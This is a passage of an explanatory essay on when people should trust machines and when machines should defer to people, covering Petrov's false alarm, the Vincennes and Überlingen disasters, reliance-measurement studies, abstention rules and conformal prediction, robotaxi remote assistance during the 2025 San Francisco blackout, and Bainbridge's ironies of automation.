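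An alarm that is wrong 91% of the time can still be worth acting on if responding takes little effort. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton had 60 students operate a simulated drill while a tone told them when a cart in a hidden window was full. Four versions of the alarm distinguished full carts from unfilled ones equally well, but one gave false alarms on 3% of the unfilled carts and another on 15%. The students responded to about 97% of the tones, with no significant difference between versions. The researchers think they did so because looking at the cart took almost no effort.

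### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded at a Soviet command centre near Moscow. Satellites had reported the launch of an American nuclear missile, and soon reported four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, the computer rated the alert's reliability "highest", and the protocol required him to base his decision on the computer. He reported a malfunction. A satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missiles.

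Base rates made him likely to be right. Suppose the system gave one false warning a year, that it would have detected any real attack, and that the chance of an American attack that year was one in 100. About 1% of warnings would then have been real. Even if the chance of an attack had been one in ten, only 9% would have been real. Nobody has published the Soviet system's true false-alarm rate, but American experience suggests one a year is plausible. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes false warnings from computer tests, worn-out chips and, in November 1979, an exercise tape that someone had mistakenly used on a live computer. The US defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable.

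The four further launch warnings added little evidence of an attack, because they came from the same satellite system and had the same cause. Petrov also expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and Soviet radar had not confirmed a launch. He knew the radar was more reliable than the satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), which carries an Associated Press interview with him. But radar could detect missiles only well after launch, so the lack of a radar detection in the first few minutes was weak evidence of a false alarm.

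Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, much higher than these calculations would suggest. His decision was still the better one, because the two possible mistakes were so unequal. Confirming a false alarm might have helped start a nuclear war, whereas dismissing a real attack would have left his leaders less time to retaliate, and retaliation would not have saved the cities already under attack. A standing rule of waiting for radar would also preserve much of the threat of retaliation, which partly answers the serious objection from believers in deterrence that this threat prevents attacks only if officers pass warnings on.

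Such a rule may have existed in practice. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and expert on nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that the Soviet leaders would have waited for radar confirmation anyway, which would make Petrov one safeguard among several. But the BBC calls a retaliatory strike "almost certain" in the political climate of the time.

The case is also poor evidence that people in general are a reliable check on such machines. It is famous because it ended well. Petrov told the BBC that his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have raised the alarm, which would mean that the safeguard depended on who was on shift.

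### When the crew misreads the machine

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off nearby. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis defence system had tracked the plane correctly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame*, the system's recorded data showed a plane climbing steadily at an airliner's speed, and at least one other American ship interpreted the same information correctly. But officers on the *Vincennes* believed the plane was fast and descending.

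The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that the Navy's investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, thought stress, task fixation and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. The officers may have already decided that the plane was hostile and read the numbers to fit. Petrov used independent information to reject a wrong output, whereas the *Vincennes* crew expected an attack and distorted correct information.

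Trusting the computer might not have saved the airliner. Aegis supplied the altitude and speed, but people had to decide what the plane was. In the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, says the false report of a descent came after the captain had received permission to fire and only 20 to 30 seconds before he did. Crowe defended the crew, so he may have played down the effect of their mistakes. Still, if his timing is right, a correct altitude reading could have stopped the launch only by changing the captain's mind in those last seconds.

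### Who has the last word in a cockpit

The collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, shows what can happen when nobody has settled in advance whether to obey the person or the machine. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at the same altitude. A controller in Zurich, working alone, noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the planes' collision-avoidance systems, which coordinate with each other, instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed their system and the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller. Both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

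The danger came from mixing the two sources, since either alone would probably have kept the planes apart. If both crews had followed the system, one plane would have climbed as the other descended. Without the system on either plane, the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level. The German investigators found that the international and company instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the Tupolev's crew had not simply ignored a clear rule.

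In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, made the rule explicit. Pilots must follow the system's instruction to climb or descend even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless obeying it would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the plane's path until the conflict is over.

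This rule gives a machine priority over a person, and comparing the possible losses supports it. An unnecessary climb does little harm, while ignoring a necessary one can kill everyone on two planes, so pilots should obey even if most of the instructions prove unnecessary. For Petrov, acting on a false alarm was the catastrophic mistake, so the same reasoning supported not acting on the machine's warning. The collision-avoidance system also has a narrow job, and pilots have only seconds to respond. A pilot who stops to weigh the evidence may run out of time, and one who overrides the system also disrupts the maneuver it has coordinated with the other plane.

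### Measuring appropriate reliance

Most decisions have no such rule, so researchers have tried to measure how well people choose between their own judgement and a machine's. Counting how often people accept right outputs and reject wrong ones isn't enough, because someone who agreed with the machine from the start may not have relied on it at all. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer first, see the AI's advice and then answer again. They calculate two rates:

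- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of all those in which the person started wrong and the AI was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which the person keeps the right answer, out of all those in which the person started right and the AI was wrong.

In a test of the measures, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with AI advice that was deliberately wrong half the time. With advice alone, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%, so these people were much better at resisting bad advice than at accepting good advice. When the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9%, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and relative self-reliance barely changed. Even with the highlighting, people's final judgments were not significantly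 more accurate than those they made on their own.

Other researchers classify the same behaviour differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three views. Ten experiments used the "traditional" view, which leaves out the person's first answer, and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' "appropriateness" view. The other two used a "dominance" view, which is based on whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. The table shows how each view classifies a wrong final answer.

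| First answer | AI's advice | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |

Over-reliance rates from two experiments may therefore measure different things. Most of the evidence also comes from people with little at stake, since 20 of the 22 experiments used novices.

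All three views judge each choice by its outcome. Guo and colleagues object that this can lead to contradictions. When a person with an AI does worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have relied on it too little. But most of the mistakes may come from accepting wrong advice, which looks like too much reliance. Guo and colleagues instead separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

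Suppose that a clerk and a program disagree on 100 claims. The program is right on 90% of the 50 claims with complete paperwork and 20% of the 50 with incomplete paperwork, and the clerk is right on the rest. Always following the program gives 55 correct decisions, which is the baseline. Following it only when the paperwork is complete gives 85, the best possible result. The clerk follows it on 40 of the complete claims and 30 of the incomplete ones, and gets 59 right.

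The clerk gets 26 fewer decisions right than the best possible result. A perfect judge who also had to follow the program 70 times would choose all 50 complete claims and 20 of the others, and get 73 right. So 12 of the 26 come from following the program too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 14 come from following it on the wrong claims, which they call discrimination loss. Telling the clerk to be more sceptical would address only the reliance loss.

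Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. They found that nearly all the loss was discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell when to follow the AI. Over-reliance, which the original researchers had suspected, accounted for very little of it, though people did follow the AI slightly too often. The best possible result is hard to estimate when every question is different, and the main estimate effectively assumes an ideal judge who knows the answers. That exaggerates how much better people could have done, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

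### Two AIs that agree

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied how people who were good at a task and wanted to win relied on AI. In 24 quiz matches, teams drawn from 23 experienced players worked with AI agents. On part of each quiz, a team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI was right 59.4% of the time. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% for always picking the better of the two AIs.

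Teams relied on AI too little more often than too much. By the researchers' count, they missed 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with an AI's correct one, and gave up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one 1.7% of the time. Both rates rose sharply when another AI agreed with the wrong answer. When one AI repeated the team's mistake, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10% of the time.

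Agreement between a person and an AI was usually a good sign in these matches, so it was reasonable to give it some weight. But an AI that agrees with a person may have made the same mistake for the same reason. The teams' success also may not carry over to other work, because the questions were written to be hard for people and AIs in different ways, which left more room for each to help the other, and because the agents used older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

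For other questions, the same players had to decide whether to let an AI answer without seeing its answer first. They could mute an AI that was losing them points. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on, although only 9% of the decisions came at the best moment. People can therefore usefully decide when to let a machine act alone, provided they see its results quickly.

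### Confidence and explanations as evidence

Confidence scores need to separate right answers from wrong ones, and they also need to mean the same thing across systems if people are to compare them. In one quiz question, players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other gave the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87%. When teams in the quiz chose an answer because of its confidence score, they were right 52.3% of the time.

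Explanations have a similar weakness, since they are useful evidence only to the extent that wrong answers would lack them. Suppose a chatbot is right 75% of the time and writes a convincing explanation for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation then raises the chance that the answer is right only to 76%. If the chatbot can instead point to a matching payslip for 95% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, finding the payslip raises the chance to about 97%.

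*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested a cue that gave no evidence of whether an AI's advice was right. In the study, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment of the photographs with one of the technical specifications. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. When people could see that the assessments agreed, they followed the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. Written explanations improved accuracy, but apparently by making people follow the AI more often. Because the AI was usually right, following it more often can improve accuracy even for people who still can't tell its good advice from its bad.

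Explanations that use examples can also persuade people to abandon correct answers. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples were better at accepting correct advice than people who saw which features had influenced the AI. But they were worse at sticking to their own correct answers than people who got no explanation.

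Explanations are more useful when they direct people to something they can check. In the quiz matches, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues in the question. One team correctly switched away from an answer that an AI had given with 95% confidence, because the other AI's explanation cited the question itself. This evidence is observational, so the AIs may have given better explanations for easier questions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who reported relying more on an AI used its explanations more and the underlying evidence less. This doesn't show that looking at the evidence makes people more sceptical, since sceptical people may be more likely to look at it.

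Guo and colleagues point out that a perfect reasoner would learn nothing new from an explanation built only from the case and the AI's output. People can still benefit from one, because they don't notice everything in front of them. A benefit clerk who reads that a refusal was based on a payslip from March can check the file to see whether the payslip belongs to the right person.

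## What should a system do when it is unsure or faulty?

The clerks, pilots and officers in the last section had to work out for themselves when to doubt a machine. A machine can do part of that job if it detects when it is faulty or unsure and responds sensibly. It may be faulty because a camera is broken, or unsure because the camera works but a tree half hides a traffic light. In either case, the machine can carry on, do less, stop, or pass the decision to someone else.

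### From detecting a fault to reaching a safe state

Suppose one of a robotaxi's distance sensors starts giving wrong readings. The car first has to detect the error, perhaps by checking whether the other sensors disagree or whether a reading is physically impossible. It then limits the damage by cutting off the sensor before its readings reach the steering software, and alerts the passenger and the company. After that, it can continue slowly on its remaining sensors, stop somewhere safe, or hand over control to a person.

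The later steps all depend on detecting the fault. If a fault occurs on one trip in 1,000 and the car detects 99% of faults, one trip in 100,000 will continue with an undetected fault. Halving the number of faults would halve that figure, but raising the detection rate to 99.9% would cut it to a tenth. A machine that fails more often can therefore be safer if it signals its failures. For example, a navigation display that goes blank once a month does little harm on a ship whose officers have another way to find their position, while one that shows a false position once a year could put the ship aground.

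People also have to notice when a system signals that it is unsure or faulty. On the *Royal Majesty*, the cable to the satellite antenna came loose, and the navigation unit switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. This was a reasonable fallback, but the unit signaled the change with only a brief alarm and a few small letters on its display. The crew kept treating the positions as satellite fixes.

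Engineers call a system fail-safe if its failures leave it in a harmless state. A lift, for example, can usually stop when something goes wrong. An aircraft's flight controls must keep working until the plane lands, so they have to be "fail-operational", which requires spare components. If two computers disagree, there is a fault, but the disagreement doesn't show which computer has it. With three, the two that agree can outvote the third, although this doesn't help if those two share a mistake.

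Driverless cars fall between the lift and the aircraft, because they can usually stop safely at the kerb but not in a freeway lane. The industry uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the standard definition needs a minimum requirement. Smith doubts that a car can be classed as able to deal with its own failures if it merely pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

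Even pulling over can be the wrong response. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a crash in San Francisco involving a self-driving Cruise car. The car misdiagnosed the crash and began to pull over with a pedestrian trapped underneath, dragging the person about 20 feet. It had sent an alert to its operations centre but did not wait for a reply. Pulling over would have been sensible if the car's diagnosis had been correct.

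### When to decline a case

Refusing to decide a case, usually by passing it to a person, is called abstention. The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in 1970. Keep q for the chance that the machine is wrong in this case and L for the loss from a wrong answer, and let r be the cost of declining. Answering loses qL on average, so the machine should decline when:

q > r/L

If fixing a wrong decision on a benefit claim takes 20 hours and handling a claim the software declines to decide takes one hour, the software should decline to decide whenever its chance of error is above 5%.

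Chow's rule treats r as a known, fixed cost. When declining means passing the case to a person, r has to include that person's mistakes. If the person has a chance h of getting this case wrong and takes time worth c to decide it, r is c + hL, and the rule becomes:

q > h + c/L

If c is the cost of ten minutes of a clerk's time, c/L is about 0.8%. The software should therefore refer a claim to a clerk when its own chance of error is more than 0.8 percentage points above the clerk's. That threshold is 3.8% if the clerk has a 3% chance of error on the claim, and 30.8% if the clerk has a 30% chance.

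People's error rate on referred cases, h, can be high because they get the cases that are hardest for the machine. Suppose a machine would err on 50 of 1,000 cases (5%). It keeps the 800 that are easiest for it, errs on 8 of them (1%), and refers the other 200 to people. The machine would have erred on 42 of those 200 (21%).

| Who decides the 200 hard cases | Errors in the 800 easy cases | Errors in the 200 hard cases | Total error rate |
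|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | 8 | 42 | 5% |
| People who err on 10% of them | 8 | 20 | 2.8% |
| People who err on 30% of them | 8 | 60 | 6.8% |

The machine gets 21% of the hard cases wrong, so referring those cases to people helps only if people get fewer than 21% of them wrong. People who get 5% of the easy cases and 30% of the hard ones wrong have an overall error rate of 10%. A manager who tested them on an ordinary mix of cases might therefore expect the result in the second row and get the one in the third.

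A machine can also learn from people's past decisions which cases to refer to them. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed this method, called "learning to defer", in 2018. Training penalizes the machine for its own error if it answers a case and for the person's error if it passes the case on. It therefore learns to refer the cases that people handle better than it does and to keep the rest, even difficult ones.

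In a 2020 paper, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag treated "defer to a person" as one more answer a model can give. Their training method always rewards the correct answer, and also rewards deferring on cases the person got right. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, the method produces a system that defers whenever the person is more likely to be right than the machine, which is the best possible rule when only accuracy counts.

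Both methods need records of what people decided and what the right answers were. They also assume that people will perform as they did before, although a clerk who now gets only hard cases may tire, or may improve with practice. Neither method, in its basic form, limits how many cases the machine can refer to people at once.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

All these rules depend on a good estimate of q, but many models are overconfident. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives a set of answers instead of just one. The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with a chosen probability, say 90%, even if the model's confidence figures are poor.

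A system can produce a set of possible answers for each case instead of a single answer. Someone first runs the model on 99 cases whose right answers are known and scores each case by how unlikely the model considered the right answer. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and note the 90th. For a new case, the set includes every answer whose score is no higher than that. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The set therefore has at least a 90% chance of containing the right answer. The system can then act when the set has one answer and refer the case when it has several.

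The 90% is an average over all cases. If 80% of cases are easy, the sets could contain the right answer for 99% of the easy cases and only 54% of the hard ones, and the average would still be 90%. The guarantee also does not apply separately to the cases the machine decides alone. Out of 1,000 cases, 100 sets may lack the right answer. If 500 of the sets contain a single answer and all 100 failures are among them, the machine will be wrong in 20% of the cases it decides alone.

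The guarantee also fails when new cases no longer resemble the old ones. If engineers calibrate a car only at working traffic lights, the guarantee does not apply when the lights are out, which is when knowing the car's limits matters most.

### Whether language models decline when they should

A language model can decline to answer by writing that it doesn't know. Some questions have no answer, for instance because they leave out a necessary fact, and others are beyond the model. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, often fail to abstain on unanswerable questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that such models distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, yet they still give an answer. If so, part of the problem is how training teaches models to act on that information.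 Companies have since replaced the models in these tests, so the failure rates may no longer apply.

Ordinary training encourages models to guess. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, guessing never scores worse than declining. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives declining a score c between 0 and 1. A model with a probability p of success then earns p on average by trying and c by declining, so it should decline when p is below c. This is Chow's rule again, with 1 − c as the relative penalty for declining.

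The right incentive did not reliably produce the right behaviour. In a maze where a program could head for a distant goal or an easily reached safe square, standard training methods soon led it to choose the safe square every time when c was 0.3 or more. When c was 0.1, it almost never chose it. These methods learn by comparing the results of different attempts, and once nearly every attempt ends the same way, there is little left to compare. Arora and colleagues therefore changed the quantity that training maximises to:

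(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

When the score is based on the logarithm of the chance of success, a program that always declines gets a very large negative score because it has almost no chance of success. The scoring therefore still favors attempting the task.

The team also trained small language models on mathematics. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting (c = 0.8) cut the share of wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share of right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

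But these figures also imply that the cautious model declined at least 73% of the problems and got at least a third of the answers it gave wrong. With c at 0.8, a model that perfectly estimated its chances of being right would get at most a fifth wrong. The training made the model decline far more often, but it was still too confident. Larger models might estimate their chances better.

### What a request for help depends on

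Driverless cars ask remote staff for advice instead of making some decisions alone. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about this practice. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help.

Markey's office also published the companies' letters. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks will carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if they get no answer. In a letter published with Interiano's, Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, argued that the raw number of requests is not very informative, because Waymo's cars ask even when they could confidently proceed and resolve the vast majority of questions before an agent answers. This is a fair objection to a simple count. But Markey had also asked what proportion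 of sessions changed the car's plan, which would avoid the problem, and Waymo withheld that figure as a trade secret.

How a system words its request affects how good the answer can be. *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* contrasts a specific question, such as whether a light is red or green, with "what do I do now?", which leaves the person to work out the whole situation. Specific questions are quicker, but an agent can answer one correctly without considering whether it is safe to move. They can also be ambiguous. In Austin, the car asked in a single question whether the vehicle was a school bus with its signals on, so the agent's "No" could have meant either that it was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

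The agent, watching by video, also sees less of the surroundings than a driver would, has weaker cues about distance, and arrives in the middle of events. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, wrote to Markey that its staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and can see the car's planned next move. Showing the planned move should help, because the agent then knows what a "yes" will lead to.

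Markey's office examined the delay in sending signals. Waymo's typical one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, where half its agents work. May Mobility reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds. The office cites research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote advice.

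The time a person takes to answer probably matters more. Waymo puts the average total wait at "a matter of seconds". At 35 miles per hour, a car travels 13 feet in 250 milliseconds and more than 250 feet in five seconds. *LAVQA* (2025) describes a car waiting for advice on whether to make a turn, where the reply may come too late for braking to prevent a collision. The car therefore has to check that an answer still fits the scene before acting on it.

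Waymo reports that agents must pass a test for each type of request, practise on recordings of real events and requalify every six months. Markey's office objects that the agents in the Philippines need only a local driving licence. Agents do need to know American road rules, and Waymo says it teaches them. But the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, so overseas staffing can't explain that error. Waymo also measures agents' accuracy and speed. Koopman worries that time pressure will push remote workers towards approving whatever gets the car moving.

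Every company assured Markey that its cars would reject dangerous advice. This is plausible when the advice conflicts with something the car detects clearly, such as a cyclist in the suggested path, but much less so when the car requests help because it can't interpret its sensor data. A car that can't tell whether a light is red has little basis for rejecting a remote worker's answer that it is green. Koopman notes that in January 2024 a Waymo ran a red light after a wrong instruction from a remote worker, and a moped rider with a green light fell, apparently reacting to the car. No injuries were reported.

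*A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* recommends that companies treat remote assistance as safety-critical until they have enough evidence that it introduces no safety risks (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025). The Austin and moped incidents support that advice.

### When many cars ask at once

Staffing is the hardest of these conditions to judge from ordinary days. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Suppose each car needs an agent 1% of the time, independently of the others. Then an average of 30 cars would need one at any moment, and almost never more than 50, so 70 agents would seem to be enough. This calculation fails if a single event makes many cars need an agent at once.

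On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights there. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes to ask a human agent for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for answers on streets that were already jammed.

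A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of the company's cars entered the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages. The count covers stops of at least two minutes, as Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this figure seems to count stoppages rather than cars.

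SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve stalled Waymos by hand at least 63 times, and that at least three of the cars hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told state regulators that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Even if that is accurate, blocking a single ambulance can be fatal.

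Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The published numbers fit that view. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer (an invented figure), 70 agents could have finished the roughly 58 hours of work in 50 minutes. So the total number of questions probably doesn't explain the backlog. Too many may have come at once, and some may have taken much longer or needed agents with a particular qualification. Smith suggested, before Waymo published its account, that companies may also be bad at sorting and assigning requests when demand exceeds capacity. Some Waymos were blocking others, so the order in which agents freed them would have mattered.

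A queue also continues to cause delays well after the surge that created it has ended. Suppose a team can answer 600 requests an hour from cars and normally receives 300. If 900 arrive in one hour, 300 will still be waiting when the hour ends. The last of those cars will wait another half hour, and the team will need another hour to clear the backlog if requests return to their normal rate.

Chow's rule implies that a car should not always ask for help at the same level of doubt. Asking does little harm when an answer takes seconds but much more when the car will block a junction for ten minutes, so the car should need a stronger reason to ask when the queue for help is long. Koopman points out in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that a company with a more cautious rule for asking may need more spare staff in a surge. Such a rule can therefore make the whole fleet less dependable even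 when it makes each car safer.

Waymo has since changed its system so that it can tell all its cars about a regional power failure. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the city's supervisors that cars at dark signals then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This should prevent the same backlog, but it also removes a check. The 7,000 crossings are weak evidence that the cars can do without that check, because Waymo has not disclosed how many involved an agent's answer.

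Zoox wrote to Markey that it monitors how busy its staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if they become overloaded. This doesn't require anyone to predict the cause of an overload, but it can't help cars that are already stuck.

More staff and better queues would not help if the cars lost contact with the agents. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the December blackout also knocked out cellular networks, and warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis stuck in the street. Waymo says that a car without a connection can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. But after an earthquake, hundreds of cars might be looking for a place to pull over at the same time, on streets that ambulances need.

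## Can people take over and undo the damage when a machine fails?

When Waymo's cars stalled during the San Francisco blackout, people could go out and move them by hand. A car that loses track of its lane at 65 miles per hour can't wait for that. A takeover, the transfer of a running task from a machine to a person, prevents lasting harm only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

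A person taking over from a machine must act early enough for the action to take effect. Suppose a car warns its driver seven seconds before it would hit a stopped truck. At 65 miles per hour, the truck is about 670 feet away. Hard braking takes about 200 feet, which the car would otherwise cover in two seconds, so the driver has five seconds to look up, see the truck and press the brake.

Office work usually allows more time. Suppose a benefit office's software wrongly cancels 200 payments on a Monday, and the money is due on Friday. If a clerk notices on Wednesday, spends a day finding the cause and restores the payments in an hour, everyone is still paid on time. Most of the delay comes from noticing the error, so a daily list of unusual cancellations would help more than faster clerks. If nobody notices for two months, the office can still pay what it owes, but it can't undo an eviction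 that happened in the meantime.

People can make recovery more likely by responding faster or by making the harm reversible for longer. Human factors research deals mostly with response speed, and software engineers have good methods for keeping harm reversible.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic reasons for doubting that people can take over well. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about process industries, in which operators control continuous processes from a control room. The argument has six premises:

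1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who now has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.
2. Physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. After a long time spent only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one.
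3. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. They also learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute.
4. Someone who controls a process by hand knows its current state and what it is likely to do next. Building up this picture takes time, and manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to do so. An operator who responds to a sudden alarm has no such chance.
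5. Even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails.
6. A takeover usually happens because something has gone wrong, so it requires unusual actions. The operator therefore needs to be more skilled than average, and less busy.

Bainbridge concluded that automation gives operators a task that only someone already in control of the process could do. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they get the least practice. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control, which leaves the operator less time to respond.

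Automation can make accidents rarer even if, as Bainbridge argues, it leaves operators less able to handle emergencies. Suppose a manually controlled plant has ten emergencies a year and its operators mishandle one in ten, causing one accident a year. Automation cuts the emergencies to one a year, but the operators, now out of practice, mishandle three in ten, so the plant has an accident about every three years. Bainbridge's argument still matters because an engineer who assumed that operators would go on mishandling only one in ten would expect one accident every ten years.

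### Whether more automation makes recovery worse

Laboratory experiments mostly support Bainbridge. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the finding that the more of a task a machine does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. They named this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. More automation was associated with both effects on performance, as well as with a lower workload and less awareness of what the system was doing.

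More automation went with better performance in routine work (an average correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) but worse performance when people had to resume the task by hand (−0.34). Only nine of the experiments measured performance after people took over. The negative correlation was far stronger, at −0.90, when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. That figure seems to come from just two experiments, so it only weakly supports the rule that people should keep choosing the actions themselves. Most of the participants were students.

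Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effect on expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator and found no support for it. Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. The automation, which helped operators run test procedures, kept working, and the "failure" was a valve that would not close. Such help might well make a broken valve easier to deal with. The experiment also had few crews and did not measure routine performance, and the operators' own ratings did fit the effect.

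The reply is convincing about this one experiment. But very little evidence from realistic workplaces remains on either side, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open there.

### How quickly drivers take over

Takeover times are easiest to measure in cars. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies in which drivers resumed control after a warning or a visible hazard. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown. Drivers who have more time tend to use it, for instance to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so a driver who took a long time may have been able to react sooner.

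Some of the differences are large compared with the average takeover time. Using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds. Drivers were 1.00 second faster the second time they took over. In a handful of studies, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a warning by sound or vibration than to one they could only see. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, and only five used real cars.

The average takeover time is a poor guide to how much warning a car should give. If 90 drivers in 100 take two seconds to take over and the other ten take nine, the average is 2.7 seconds, yet even a seven-second warning is too short for one driver in ten. Real takeover times are skewed in the same way, with some drivers much slower than the rest. The measurement also usually stops when the driver first steers or brakes, which may be well before the driver has the car under control.

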